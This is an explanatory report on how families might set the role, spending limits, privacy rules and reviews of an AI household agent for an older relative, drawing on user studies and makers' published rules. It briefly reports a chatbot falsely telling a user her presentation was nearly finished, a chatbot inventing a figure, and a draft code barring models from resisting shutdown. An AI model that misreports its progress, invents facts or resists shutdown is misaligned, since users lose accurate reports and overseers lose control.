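People who expect over-reliance argue that mistakes put users off less than one might think. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, home and office visits, and interviews. Those who felt AI made them more capable hardly changed how they used it after an error, even a serious one. One business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed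 ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot.

She may have been right that the chatbot helped her more than it harmed her, so continuing to use it was not necessarily over-reliance. A medical student in the study said an error couldn't break his trust in the chatbot because he had never trusted it. But when he asked for investment advice, he didn't notice an invented figure until long into the conversation, so his stated distrust hadn't led him to check. The study recruited only people who used AI every day, which excluded anyone who had quit after a bad mistake. It shows that many committed users tolerate errors, but not how common such users are.

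Anthropic's data on Claude Code are the best evidence on how people's supervision of an agent changes with experience. Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval for all actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 used it in more than 40%.

The same people also interrupted the agent more often, so what looks like growing over-reliance may not be. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns (the stretches of work between one instruction and the next), and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving every step to watching for trouble. Among the company's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Giving an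 agent more freedom can be sensible if it makes fewer mistakes.

There are good reasons to doubt that households would do the same. Programmers often watch the agent work, and they can run the code to see whether it does what they wanted. A family can't test an insurance claim that way, and may be asleep when the agent sends it. The people who reached 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, so some of the increase may come from doubters leaving rather than users becoming more trusting. And Anthropic did not measure how many errors users missed after they stopped approving each step, so there isn't enough evidence to call the change over-reliance.

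Both sides may be right about different people. In Apptopia's data from early 2026, about 68% of heavy chatbot users were still heavy users a month later and almost none had stopped, while about half of light users had stopped. An average of the two groups would wrongly suggest that most people moderately like the product. If household agents follow this pattern, most people who give them up will do so early, and those who remain will increasingly be people who depend on the agent.

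In the first few weeks, families will probably give up on an agent more often than they rely on it too much. Over-reliance will probably be the more expensive failure later, because an agent that nobody checks can go on spending money. This forecast is based on evidence about chatbots and programmers, not families. Berlinger (2026) notes in *Building a Companion* that nobody yet has long-term data on older adults' use of AI tools.

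The two failures can also happen together. A man who stops opening the app but leaves the agent connected may count as a lost user, even though he now relies on it more than when he read every message.

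## Whom should a household agent answer to when family members disagree?

Suppose a daughter sets up an agent to help her mother with bills and appointments. A few months later, the agent's records show that the mother has paid the gas bill twice and missed a hospital appointment. The daughter would want to know, but her mother would rather she didn't find out, because after the last mistake the daughter started sending her brochures for sheltered housing. If the agent says nothing, it has in effect sided with the mother.

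Hearing aids don't raise this problem. Telecare sensors do, but somebody usually decides who will receive the alerts when the sensors are installed, and a movement sensor can only report movement. An agent that reads email and pays bills collects far more information about a person, and the question of whom to tell can arise each time it finds something.

### Buyers, users, people watched and visitors

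Families struggle to agree on what an agent is for partly because it affects each member differently. A daughter may pay for the agent while her mother uses it most. The father may never speak to it, though its records show his spending, and a visiting grandson may not know it is there. The daughter can cancel the subscription and the mother can stop talking to the agent, but the father can do neither. Family members also depend on each other in other ways, so a mother who needs her daughter to drive her to the hospital may accept an agent she dislikes to avoid a quarrel.

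Berridge and Wetle (2019), in *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology*, separately interviewed 18 older women who were Meals on Wheels clients and 10 of their adult children about location tracking, motion sensors and web cameras. They asked how each device would affect things like privacy, safety and the relationship between parent and child. Berridge (2024) later reported that whenever a parent and child disagreed about a device, the child favoured it. She also quoted a carer who said, "I would love it and my mom would hate it", to illustrate why carers avoid the conversation.

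The sample included only ten adult children, so "whenever" covers few disagreements. But if the pattern is general, it matters a good deal, because the adult child often buys the device and sets it up. A family that avoids the subject will then tend to get what the child wanted.

Visitors complicate this question further. In *Not in the Café*, LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues held focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94 at an independent living facility in the northeastern United States. In one session, 19 of them briefly tried two voice prototypes and discussed storyboards, short illustrated stories about imagined situations. In one story, a woman is telling visiting relatives about events at her facility when her AI companion remarks that she hasn't been to one for over a week. A resident called this "tattling" and said "we didn't come here to report to our family". In another story, a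 woman starts a slice of cake in front of her son, and the companion reminds her that she is pre-diabetic.

The companion in these stories reveals what the woman wanted kept private by saying something reasonable in front of other people, not by sending anyone a report. This could still happen to an owner who has switched off all sharing with her family.

### The case for each answer

The simplest answer is that the agent should serve the older person, since it is her money and her diary. She will also only tell the agent about a fall in the garden if she trusts it not to tell her daughter, so an agent that reports to the daughter may soon learn little from her. This answer works less well once she can no longer judge her own situation. If a caller convinces her that her savings aren't safe in the bank, an agent that does whatever she asks could help her send them to him.

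The best argument for having the agent answer to the carer is that she has to deal with the consequences. When her mother's gas bill goes unpaid, the daughter spends Saturday morning on the phone. She may also notice changes that her mother can't see in herself, and she already does much of the unseen work of keeping other equipment going. But a carer's interests can differ from those of the person she cares for. An anxious daughter may want to know more than her mother is comfortable with, and a son who expects to inherit has his own reasons to keep her spending down.

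An agent could also serve the whole household. Tasks like ordering food or planning a birthday aren't private to one person, and a shared agent can settle small arguments about who did what. *Co-creating Humanistic AI AgeTech to Support Dynamic Care Ecosystems* suggests that an AI might mediate between people instead of being loyal to one of them, and that an older person may find it less paternalistic than an overprotective relative. Mediation works when a compromise is possible. But if a mother wants something kept from her daughter and the daughter wants to be told everything, the agent needs a rule about who prevails, because otherwise whoever set it up will probably get their way.

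The remaining option is for the agent to answer to the older person while she is well, and increasingly to her carers as her health declines. Families already do something similar when a parent hands over control of the bank account. The difficulty is deciding when to make the change.

Suppose ten of 100 older people are declining, and agents check everyone's records for signs of it. The agents flag eight of the ten, but also nine of the 90 who are well. If a flag were enough to transfer control, nine of the 17 people who lost it would lose it by mistake. Leaving the decision to the daughter avoids this error, but she would then decide when to take control from her own parent.

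### Whom older people want an agent to work for

In *Dynamic Agent Affiliation* (2024), Chang, Lee and colleagues put the question to 38 people, mostly at senior centres in poorer neighbourhoods. Eighteen were healthy older adults, ten were older adults in early cognitive decline, and ten were carers for those in decline. In sessions of about an hour, the researchers showed them two to nine storyboards from a set of 25. In one, an agent accompanies a woman to an appointment, and her son later asks the agent about it.

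Both the healthy older adults and those already in cognitive decline expected the agent to answer gradually less to them and more to their carers as their minds declined. Healthy people wanted it to decide as they would, while those in decline preferred it to decide as their carers would, partly because they worried about being a burden. People without children imagined a closer relationship with the agent and were more willing to hand control directly to it, though they may also have nobody else to notice when it makes a mistake.

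The team used the same method in a second study, *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (Chang, Reig and colleagues, 2025). They spoke to 16 older adults who considered themselves healthy and nine pairs, each an older adult with memory problems and a family carer. In one story, Pat insists on driving to the doctor and tells her son that stopping at a green light was a one-off. The agent then mentions that she also veered onto the shoulder and nearly missed a stop sign that week. In another, an agent locks the front door when a man with a history of wandering tries to leave, and messages his wife.

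Many of the healthy participants feared that accepting an agent for memory problems would make them more likely to develop dementia, much as they worried that getting a fall detector would make them more likely to fall. This resembles Hocking's argument that using a device can mean accepting an unwelcome picture of oneself. Others didn't think they would ever need such an agent. When a story showed an agent noticing unpaid bills, a 71-year-old man said other people might forget, but he didn't.

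The same group also wanted an agent that would already know them well if they did decline. They can't easily have both, because an agent adopted after the first symptoms hasn't had years to learn how they live. Chang and colleagues suggest that people might adopt an agent much earlier, for ordinary jobs such as coordinating a busy family's schedule, so that it is familiar by the time they need more help.

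People in early decline were more willing to have an agent straight away, and hoped it would ease the burden on their carers. A 69-year-old man said that if he often made mistakes with money, "my children need to know". But they also hoped the agent would speak up for them when they no longer could. A 70-year-old woman wanted her legal paperwork to include the agent, along with her wishes for her last days. The carers, who felt responsible for what happened, mostly wanted to control the agent themselves.

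These wishes conflict because an agent that makes decisions as a son would can't also stand up to him when he ignores what his mother wanted. Chang and colleagues leave open how an agent should choose when the older person wants it to take her side and the carer wants to be in charge. A gradual shift towards the carer, which looks like the most popular answer, therefore doesn't settle the hardest cases.

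One story from the second study shows why people might want an outsider. A 73-year-old woman described her 92-year-old mother-in-law, who had knocked about four side mirrors off her car and wouldn't stop driving. Her children said nothing, and she stopped only when a mechanic told her he couldn't pass the car at inspection. The woman thought her mother-in-law might have listened to an agent because it would be "like a stranger". That may be true at first, but an agent that has been in the house for five years and talks to the children would be much less like one.

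The differences between healthy and declining people are tentative for several reasons. The two groups in the second study saw different stories, one set about healthy characters and the other about characters with memory problems, which may explain some of the difference in their answers. The groups also overlapped, since seven of the 16 "healthy" people reported memory problems in a questionnaire, and only one person in the other group had a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment. Those in decline also answered with their carers beside them, so they may have been reluctant to say that they didn't want their carer to control the agent.

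The findings on healthy people also differ somewhat. In the first study they reacted positively to the idea of an agent, but in the second many resisted it. Nobody in either study had lived with an agent, so their answers reflect hopes and fears, and they might feel differently the first time an agent told their children something.

### What people already keep from their children

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Lee, Deshields and colleagues (2025) studied how ten older Americans on low incomes, all of whom reported cognitive decline, arranged help from day to day. They deliberately didn't ask anyone to imagine an agent. They interviewed each person together with one of their carers three times, about a week apart, starting with a 90-minute visit to one of their homes.

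Many of the older people hid the help they needed from their adult children but were open about it with neighbours. One 86-year-old woman used a power wheelchair and had a catheter. Her next-door neighbour came in each morning to help her put on her trousers, and other friends filled in when the neighbour couldn't. She left her front door unlocked so they could get in, and she made sure her son didn't find out. He worked full time and had three college-age children, and she wanted to stay independent of him.

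Even a neighbour giving a lift to an appointment would typically hear only the time and the address, not the reason for the visit or who else was helping. An agent that coordinated all this help would hold the complete list, which these people had been careful to keep from everyone else. If it shared the list with the family by default, it would undo an arrangement that worked for the people being helped.

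But the secrecy also hid problems. The researchers saw rooms with only narrow paths between the piles. People skipped meals, put off bathing because they were afraid of falling, and cancelled doctors' appointments when getting there seemed too much effort. They often did this to avoid burdening anyone, but Lee and colleagues think it made them more likely to be forced to move out of their homes. Their carers didn't mention what wasn't getting done, perhaps because some were too tactful and others saw the person too often to notice gradual changes.

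Lee and colleagues suggest passing on different amounts of information at different stages. Early on, the agent could send a nearby friend one small task without giving the reason. If a neighbour is already going to the pharmacy, for example, it could ask her to collect a prescription. Later it could send distant relatives a brief summary. This would get people some help without exposing everything, but nobody has tested it, and someone still has to decide when to move to the later stage.

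The study is good evidence that older people manage what their families know, because it concerns things they were doing at the time. It is much weaker evidence of what their children would want, because only one of the ten pairs was a parent and an adult child, while five were friends or neighbours. The 86-year-old's son got cross with her for not ringing more often, and he might have minded the morning visits less than she feared.

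### Persuading a parent to accept help

An agent can also take sides by trying to change somebody's mind. *Exploring Expectations, Ethical Dimensions, and Values for Voice-Enabled AI Assistants* (Singh and Martin-Hammond, 2026) describes eight workshops run over four months in 2024, four with older adults who received care and four with family carers. Participants designed imaginary voice assistants and then criticised them.

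One of the carers' top priorities was an assistant that would persuade older people to accept help, medication or equipment. One carer imagined Harrison Ford telling a parent that it was fine to wear an adult diaper. Another carer, herself an older adult, thought people got over such embarrassment by themselves and said "a diaper is a diaper". The older adults wanted information and contact with other people, and persuasion wasn't among their main priorities. One wanted a "kill switch" for an assistant that went too far.

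The study included only three older adults and six carers, so it can't show how common either view is. The groups also overlapped, since four of the carers counted as older adults. But it's easy to understand why a carer would want an agent to persuade her father if he keeps refusing his tablets. Rules about disclosure don't address the problem this creates. The agent could keep all of his secrets and still work for his daughter by bringing up the tablets every morning in whatever tone had worked best before, and he would find it hard to object if he thought the agent worked for him.

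The kill switch leaves open who else can turn the agent back on. If the daughter runs the account, an agent her father switches off may stay off only until her next visit.

### Teenagers want to tell their parents themselves

Parents and children have a similar dispute, but the parent has legal authority and the child is expected to become more independent over time. Wen, Liu and Yao (2025), in *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety*, worked with 13 American parent-child pairs in which the children were aged 13 to 15. They interviewed each person alone for 20 minutes, then brought each pair back a week later for two hours to design agents and decide what data the agents could share.

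The families imagined three helpers that would deal with safety as part of other work: a household manager that might spot scam emails, a tutor that could also teach safe driving, and a sort of family therapist. They didn't ask for an agent just for safety. They wanted each helper to keep its information separate from the others'. One father said the other helpers shouldn't automatically have a right to the therapist's information.

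The teenagers had different views on talking to an AI. One girl liked the idea of talking to one every day about messages from friends that were hard to discuss with her parents. A 13-year-old boy told his mother that a "talking buddy" was stupid, although he also said that AI wouldn't judge him. In general, the children wanted to talk a problem through with the agent first and then tell their parents in their own words. Parents welcomed this but wanted the important conversations to happen face to face.

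Wen and colleagues turned these wishes into a procedure. Parents would set the threshold for serious matters, such as a mention of self-harm. When a conversation crossed it, the agent would explain to the teenager that their parents needed to know and help the teenager prepare to tell them. If the teenager hadn't told them within an agreed time, the agent would do so and let the teenager know. In an immediate emergency, the agent would tell the parents directly.

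This gives a teenager more say than ordinary monitoring software does. A version of it might suit a parent in early decline, who could have a few days to tell her daughter about the missed appointment herself. But the families only imagined these agents, and the teenagers worked out the sharing rules with a parent in the room. Most of the families were also fairly well off. Only one child from each took part, so the study offers little evidence about siblings who want different things. Because parents alone set the threshold, a strict parent could set it so low that nothing stayed private.

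### Whose instructions count under the makers' rules

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules about whose instructions their models should follow. The rules distinguish between roles such as developer and user, but they don't specify whose instructions to follow when a mother and her daughter disagree.

Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, from operators (the businesses that build products on Claude) and from users, and generally trusts them in that order. If there are several users and the operator explains how much authority each has, Claude should generally go along with it, so different users can be in charge of different matters. The constitution's example is a workplace project in which one person is responsible for design and another for resources.

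A company could use this to build a family product in which the mother has the final say over her medical appointments and her daughter over the shared shopping. But the company or the family would have to decide who has the final say over what. Other people who appear in a conversation or an email don't have a user's authority, though Claude should still be considerate towards them. If a son emails asking for his mother's bank statements, Claude should treat his request as information, not as an order. That protects her if the agent is hers, but also means that a husband who objects to his wife's agent reading his messages can't instruct it to stop.

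OpenAI's Model Spec puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Text in an email or on a web page has no authority by default. Within the same level, a later instruction generally replaces an earlier one that conflicts with it. This makes sense when one person changes her mind, but if a mother and daughter share an account, both count as the user, and the agent may follow whichever of them typed last.

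In practice, access to the account may matter more than either document. If a daughter opens a Dots or Muse account in her mother's name and keeps the password, the agent may treat the daughter's instructions as her mother's.

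## What a household could agree about an agent's role, abilities and limits, and when to review it

Makers' rules don't settle whom an agent should obey when a mother and daughter disagree, so they will have to decide that themselves. They can also decide what the agent is for, what it may spend, and when to review these decisions. A few parts of such an agreement are based on trials or short experiments, others on observation of how people live with devices, and the rest on analogy.

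### How designers manage expectations

Companies already make many of these decisions for households. In *From Rights to Rites* (2026), Vishwarupe, Fléchais and colleagues at the University of Oxford interviewed 33 people who design, build or research smart-home products at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The researchers call their interviewees' work expectations management, and describe it as a cycle of shaping, calibrating and repairing.

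A company shapes expectations before anyone uses the product, through its default settings, its tone and what it tells people during set-up. Once the product is in homes, staff look for signs of discomfort, such as people hesitating or no longer talking to the device, and then change its timing or how much it does without asking. If the product oversteps, they have to fix the fault, which one participant called the easy part, but also admit what happened and change the product so that it doesn't happen again.

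The designers kept running into the same four tensions. The household examples in the table are invented.

| Tension | Household example | What designers do |
|---|---|---|
| Automation and autonomy | The agent orders dinner before its owner has thought about what she wants | Delegate limited jobs, make actions reversible, ask permission |
| Helpfulness and intrusiveness | A reminder about tablets is welcome at breakfast but embarrassing in front of guests | Adjust the tone and timing, and make it easy to refuse |
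| Personalisation and predictability | The agent learns that she buys gin on Fridays and starts suggesting it | Ask for consent in stages, and limit learning about sensitive subjects |
| Transparency and obscurity | She wants to know that it reads her email, but doesn't want a notice for every message | Show a small constant signal, and explain more on request |

Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge the study's main limit, which is that its participants were designers and not members of households. Designers can only guess why a user goes silent. A woman who stops answering her speaker may be offended, in hospital or content, and her daughter can find out by asking. The company also makes all the adjustments in this cycle. A household agreement would use the same three stages but let the people in the home make some of the adjustments.

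### Role: what the agent is for

A mother and daughter can agree to have an agent without agreeing on its role. It may help to ask each of them whether they picture a carer, a pet, a warden or a tool. A carer looks after the mother and takes over some of what she used to do, while a pet keeps her company and leaves her to run her own life. A warden watches her and tells her what to do. A tool does a job when she asks. If the daughter thinks she has bought a carer, her mother may still take its reminders as orders from a warden.

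They also need to decide what people will keep doing. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) adapts a framework by the design researcher Miso Kim and distinguishes four kinds of autonomy. All four matter in grocery shopping. Decision-making autonomy means the mother chooses what she eats. Goal-oriented autonomy means the agent helps with something she wants to do, such as cooking for friends on Sundays. Control autonomy means she can change the agent's settings. Social responsibility autonomy concerns how her use of the agent affects other people. If a neighbour has always brought her shopping and stayed for coffee, home delivery saves the neighbour a trip but may end the visits.

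In a review of research on conversational agents for older people's health, An found no study that explicitly addressed social responsibility autonomy. The worry about the neighbour therefore rests on an analogy with telecare, where researchers list reduced human contact as a risk. Still, a family can write down which visits and phone calls should continue with very little effort.

### Abilities: "can do it" and "does it every time"

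An agent that can do a job may still sometimes fail at it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistent 18 AI models were on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in sets of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. But the same five got all four variants right four times each in an average of 86% of the sets.

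Repeating a question made much less difference than varying it. The five models got the same question right four times in a row 94% to 98% of the time. When one of the better models made a mistake in a set of four questions, it usually got only one of them wrong. A family that tests an agent by ordering the usual milk four times will therefore learn little about what the agent does when the shop runs out of it. It would learn more by also testing that case, a change of delivery day, and an order that the family amends halfway through.

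Household members also can't count on the agent's answers to show when they are uncertain. Answers expressed doubt or offered alternatives in only 7% of the failures examined for OpenAI's models, 14% for Google's and 39% for Anthropic's, according to an AI system that classified them. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which is a good reason not to ask an agent to identify a tablet from a photograph.

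Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and they gave the models no tools, so these figures are not error rates for household tasks. People also made mistakes, answering the original question in each set correctly 91% of the time. But small error rates add up over many repetitions. Suppose an agent gives two reminders a day, each with a 99% chance of being right. If mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong or missing reminder in a 30-day month is 45%.

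### Limits: spending, privacy and stopping

A family can sort jobs into those the agent does alone, those it asks about first, and those it never does. A broad job like "shopping" needs to be split into steps first. An divides the search for health information into stages, from noticing a need to digesting the results, and considers how much the agent should do at each. Grocery shopping can be divided the same way. The agent might notice that the coffee is running out and add some to the basket on its own, but ask before it pays.

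A spending cap needs a monthly limit as well as a limit per order. With only a cap of £40 per order, an agent that mistakenly ordered every day could spend £1,200 in 30 days. A monthly cap of £160 would stop it after four orders. But a cap typed as an instruction works only if the agent follows it. A prepaid card that holds £160 and can't go overdrawn limits the loss even if the agent ignores the instruction.

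The family must also decide who can see what information. In *Rules for Robots*, Xi and Oehlberg (2026) worked with six people aged 71 to 82 in Canada to design privacy rules for a home robot. All six wanted complete control over the rules. Several would start with the robot revealing almost nothing, and one of them would loosen the rules as he came to trust it. He also wanted a record of what it had told whom, since the rules only show what is supposed to happen.

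Strict privacy can be dangerous too. One participant wrote a story in which a woman collapses at home and her robot won't tell the ambulance crew what medicines she takes, because she had told it to keep them private. Rules can also miss things they should cover. A couple in the study pointed out that a robot told not to discuss "inheritance" might still repeat that someone was leaving John some money. It therefore helps to add examples to a rule and to make an exception for emergencies. These ideas come from six people who had never lived with the robot, so they show what some older people want but not whether it would work.

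Makers also set limits on their agents, some of which a household could not enforce by itself. Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. The draft bars the company's in-house models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, as Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. An off switch, for example, is of little use to a household if the agent resists it.

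But a maker's rule that a model must accept shutdown doesn't settle whether a visiting son may shut down his mother's agent. The draft is also meant for models developed in 2027 and beyond, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026).

### An agreement for Doreen and Alison

Doreen, an invented example, is 79, lives alone and has early memory problems. She sometimes buys things twice and has missed a few appointments, but she can explain what an agent would do for her and what she doesn't want it to do. Her daughter Alison lives in another town. Her neighbour Joan has a key and comes round on Thursdays. The agent can shop, send email and give reminders.

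Before they discuss it, Doreen and Alison each write down what they want. Doreen wants to stop carrying heavy bags and to remember choir practice. Alison is worried about hospital appointments and would like to see her mother's email, but Doreen refuses. The plan needs Joan's help, so they invite her, and they agree on ten lines.

| What they write | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The agent works for Doreen. It helps with shopping, email and reminders, and isn't there to check up on her. | Observation: many older people choose what their children know |
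| Alison still rings on Sundays, and Joan still comes for coffee on Thursdays. | Analogy with telecare |
| We judge each job separately. For six weeks, Joan helps Doreen compare deliveries with the list on the kitchen pad. | Experiments: people carry confidence from one task to the next, and learn whom to trust when they see the right answers |
| It can reorder things from Doreen's usual list without asking, up to £40 an order and £160 a month. | Analogy with limits on bank cards |
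| It asks Doreen before buying anything else, and reads each email to her before sending it. | Experiments: making people stop and think can reduce over-reliance |
| It never takes out a subscription, changes a password or gives advice about tablets. | Analogy with makers' lists of risky actions |
| Alison sees only the monthly total, unless Doreen misses a hospital appointment and hasn't told her within two days. Ambulance staff can have the list of medicines. | Observation for the privacy; analogy with rules that families imagined for teenagers for the two days |
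| Anyone in the house can stop it. Only Doreen can start it again. | Analogy with emergency stop buttons on machines |
| We talk after one week and six weeks, then every three months. We also talk after an update, a mistake that costs more than £20, or a stay in hospital. | Trials of follow-up for hearing aids, with mixed results |
| Doreen can end this without giving a reason. A list in the kitchen drawer has her regular orders, appointments and connected accounts. | Observation of families whose robot's maker closed |

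The lines based on experiments aren't much more certain than the others, because the experiments were short and had low stakes. The first two review dates match those in the FAMOUS trial.

Doreen and Alison enter each rule that the product has a setting for and then test it, because writing a rule down doesn't make the agent follow it. For the other rules, they need another way to enforce them or should withhold the access. If they can't stop the agent from reading messages from Doreen's bank, for example, she could have the bank write to a different email address.

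### The first six weeks

Alison comes for the weekend to help set up the agent. They start with only reminders and add shopping on the fourth day, once Doreen is used to the voice. A designer whom Vishwarupe and colleagues interviewed recommended giving a device more freedom in steps, and "letting people say no" at each step.

When Alison phones after a week, Doreen says it's going well. Alison asks what the agent did yesterday, and learns that the tablet reminder comes while her mother is in the bath. They move it to breakfast. Doreen also mentions that the agent announced a clinic appointment in front of Joan. Doreen would rather Joan didn't know about the clinic, so the agent will now send reminders about Doreen's health silently to her phone.

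At six weeks, they look at the record of the 90 items the agent has delivered. All 82 from the usual list were correct, but two of the eight substitutes were wrong. Joan can stop checking ordinary deliveries, and the agent will ask before it accepts a substitute. The agent could still make mistakes with the usual list. One that got 3.6% of such items wrong would have about a 5% chance of getting all 82 right, but even that error rate would be acceptable for groceries.

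The emails have gone less well. Doreen changed five of the 12 drafts, mostly because they didn't sound like her, so the agent will keep reading them to her first.

She also asks the agent every morning whether she has taken her tablets, a use nobody planned. It tells her that it reminded her at half past eight, and she has been treating that as a yes. They change its answer to "Please look in your pillbox", and Alison buys a pillbox with a compartment for each day.

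### An update and a wrong purchase

In the fourth month, an update lets the agent buy from many more shops, and it starts suggesting things that Doreen might like. Neither she nor Alison reads the update notice. Doreen just tells her daughter that "it's got very chatty". Their agreement calls for a review after an update, but they only hold one because Alison asks what has changed. A designer at one of the three companies described the same problem, saying that an assistant had become pushy over several releases although nothing had technically broken.

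They turn the suggestions off and check that the old limits still apply. Then they try four slightly different orders, including one for something that is out of stock and one that Doreen cancels halfway through. Joan checks the next three deliveries. An update that only changed the agent's voice wouldn't need these checks.

In the seventh month, Doreen asks for a new kettle. The agent shows her one for £38 and asks whether to buy it, and she says yes. But she bought the same kettle a week earlier, and it is still in its box in the hall.

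The agent did what they had agreed. The safeguard failed because it depended on Doreen's memory, which she has trouble with. A better question would have been "You bought this kettle last Monday. Do you want another?"

Doreen and Alison return the kettle and tell the agent to check the past three months of orders before it asks about a purchase. Doreen then tests the change by asking for something else she bought recently. She is embarrassed, and Alison is tempted to approve every purchase herself from now on. But that would give her mother good reason to hide the next mistake, so Alison leaves the spending limits alone and tells her, truthfully, that the agent's question was a bad one.

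Alison knows about the kettle only because her mother told her. Under their agreement she sees only the monthly total, in which an extra £38 is easy to miss. If she saw every purchase, she would catch more mistakes, but Doreen would lose the privacy that made her willing to have the agent.

### When Doreen's memory gets worse

After a year and a half, Doreen has missed two hospital appointments in a month and can no longer explain what the agent does. They had agreed at an earlier review that either would lead to a conversation and a visit to the doctor. Control would not pass to Alison automatically, since a bad month may have another cause, such as an infection or new tablets.

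One participant in Xi and Oehlberg's study suggested that the robot should regularly check whether its owner was thinking as clearly as before, and that its rules about what to say in public should expire if not. Others would then give control to whoever held power of attorney, the legal authority to act for the owner. One man wanted a second person to witness important changes, in case the two of them saw things differently.

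Doreen signed a power of attorney while she could still make that decision, and chose Joan as the witness. Her daughter, Alison, now approves any purchase over £10 and sees all the appointments. Doreen still chooses her food and writes to her friends in private, because her memory problems with money don't justify letting Alison read her messages.

They also have to ask whether the agent still suits her. A reminder doesn't help someone who has forgotten what the tablets are for, and a voice in an empty room may frighten her. Adding more reminders would then be a mistake, and a person may need to visit instead.

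### Ending the arrangement

Six months later, Doreen moves into a flat where staff provide meals and help with tablets. She no longer needs the agent, and says she won't miss it. They take the following steps, in order, to stop using it.

1. They copy out the appointments, regular orders and log-in details before closing anything.
2. They make sure that the staff have taken over the tablets.
3. They cancel the repeat orders.
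4. They disconnect the agent from her email, the shops and the card.
5. They close the account and ask the company to delete her data.
6. Alison checks the next two bank statements for charges that they missed.

If they closed the account first, they might lose the only list of what the agent had been doing. They could also have practised doing without the agent by pausing it for a day at each three-monthly review, then adding anything that went wrong to the list in the kitchen drawer. This practice would help even more if the company closed the service at short notice.

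### Will families do the paperwork?

Most families have never written an agreement about a television or a washing machine, and they may not write one about an agent. Xi and Oehlberg's volunteers took part in five sessions on the subject, yet one man still expected managing detailed rules to be "awfully laborious". Another said he could discuss privacy rules easily only because he had been talking about them for four weeks. Someone new to the subject would need some material to start from.

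The participants responded with default rules that people could change. Doreen and Alison could start from a printed page with the ten lines filled in, and discuss only the ones they disliked. If the first conversation takes 45 minutes, the one-week call 10, the six-week review 20 and three later reviews 15 each, the first year takes two hours, plus Joan's time on Thursdays. That seems reasonable for an agent with a bank card, but it's far too much for one that only gives recipes and the weather.

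A family that won't do even this could take five minutes to agree on what the agent may spend, who can see what information, and when they will next discuss it. They would miss some problems but limit the harm from the worst ones.

### Agreeing under pressure

A written agreement can also make pressure look like consent. If Doreen depends on Alison and so accepts a rule she hates, Alison can later point to the signature as evidence that her mother agreed.

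It helps a little if Alison and Doreen write their first answers separately, because Alison can't steer what her mother writes. Joan or a nurse could also ask Doreen, alone, which lines she would change if nobody minded. If Alison and Doreen disagreed on six lines and Alison got her way on all six, Doreen probably gave in rather than agreed.

None of this protects someone from a relative who wants her money. Xi and Oehlberg cite an estimate that as many as one in ten older people in Canada experience abuse. For an older person who is being abused, an agreement could be worse than none if it persuades a bank or social worker that the relative has permission. A bank or social worker who suspects abuse should speak to the older person alone and give the agreement very little weight.

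### What makers could do instead

Much of this work belongs with the companies that sell agents. A company can build a spending cap, a readable record and a clear notice of each update, which families can't build themselves. It only has to do so once for millions of families to benefit, including those who never discuss the agent. If the agent had checked for recent purchases by default, Doreen would not have ended up with a second kettle.

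But makers can't choose the right settings for each household. No company knows that Doreen minds Joan hearing about the clinic, or that she normally spends £40 a week on shopping. Companies also benefit when people use their products more, so a maker may set an agent to make more suggestions than a household would like. It makes sense for makers to supply safe defaults and working settings, and for households to change the few that matter to them. Families can't make up for missing settings by negotiating harder.

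### What a trial would measure

A trial should compare three groups. One would set up the agent in the usual way, another would get safe defaults, and the third would get the same defaults and also make an agreement. Without the defaults-only group, researchers couldn't tell whether the agreement or the defaults had helped. All three groups should get the same number of phone calls. The trial should last at least a year so that it includes some real updates.

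The main outcome could be how many harmless planted errors each household catches. Suppose households with defaults alone catch 50% of them and those with an agreement catch 65%. If each household faced one error, researchers would need about 170 households in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Planting several errors per household would reduce the number of households needed. The errors should vary in importance, because people who ignore the wrong brand of tea might still notice a wrong appointment.

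The researchers should also record the following.

- How much time each person spends on checking, including neighbours
- How much money the household loses to mistakes
- Whether each person, asked separately, can say what the agent may do and who sees what
- Whether the agent tells anyone something that its owner wanted kept private
- How often relatives and friends visit or phone
- Why people stop using the agent, and whether they disconnect its accounts

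The older person should be interviewed alone about her autonomy. An suggests asking whether people feel able to direct the conversation with an agent, change its settings and pursue their own goals with its help, and whether they are comfortable with its wider social effects. Nobody has yet tested the proposed questionnaire. Researchers would need to check, for example, whether someone with memory problems gives similar answers a week apart.

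Continued use should not be the measure of success, because one household may choose to give up its agent and disconnect it properly, while another may keep using it because the mother is afraid to object. If families with agreements caught no more errors than families without them, and their older members had no more say, the extra conversations would not be worth the time, and the money would be better spent on safe defaults.
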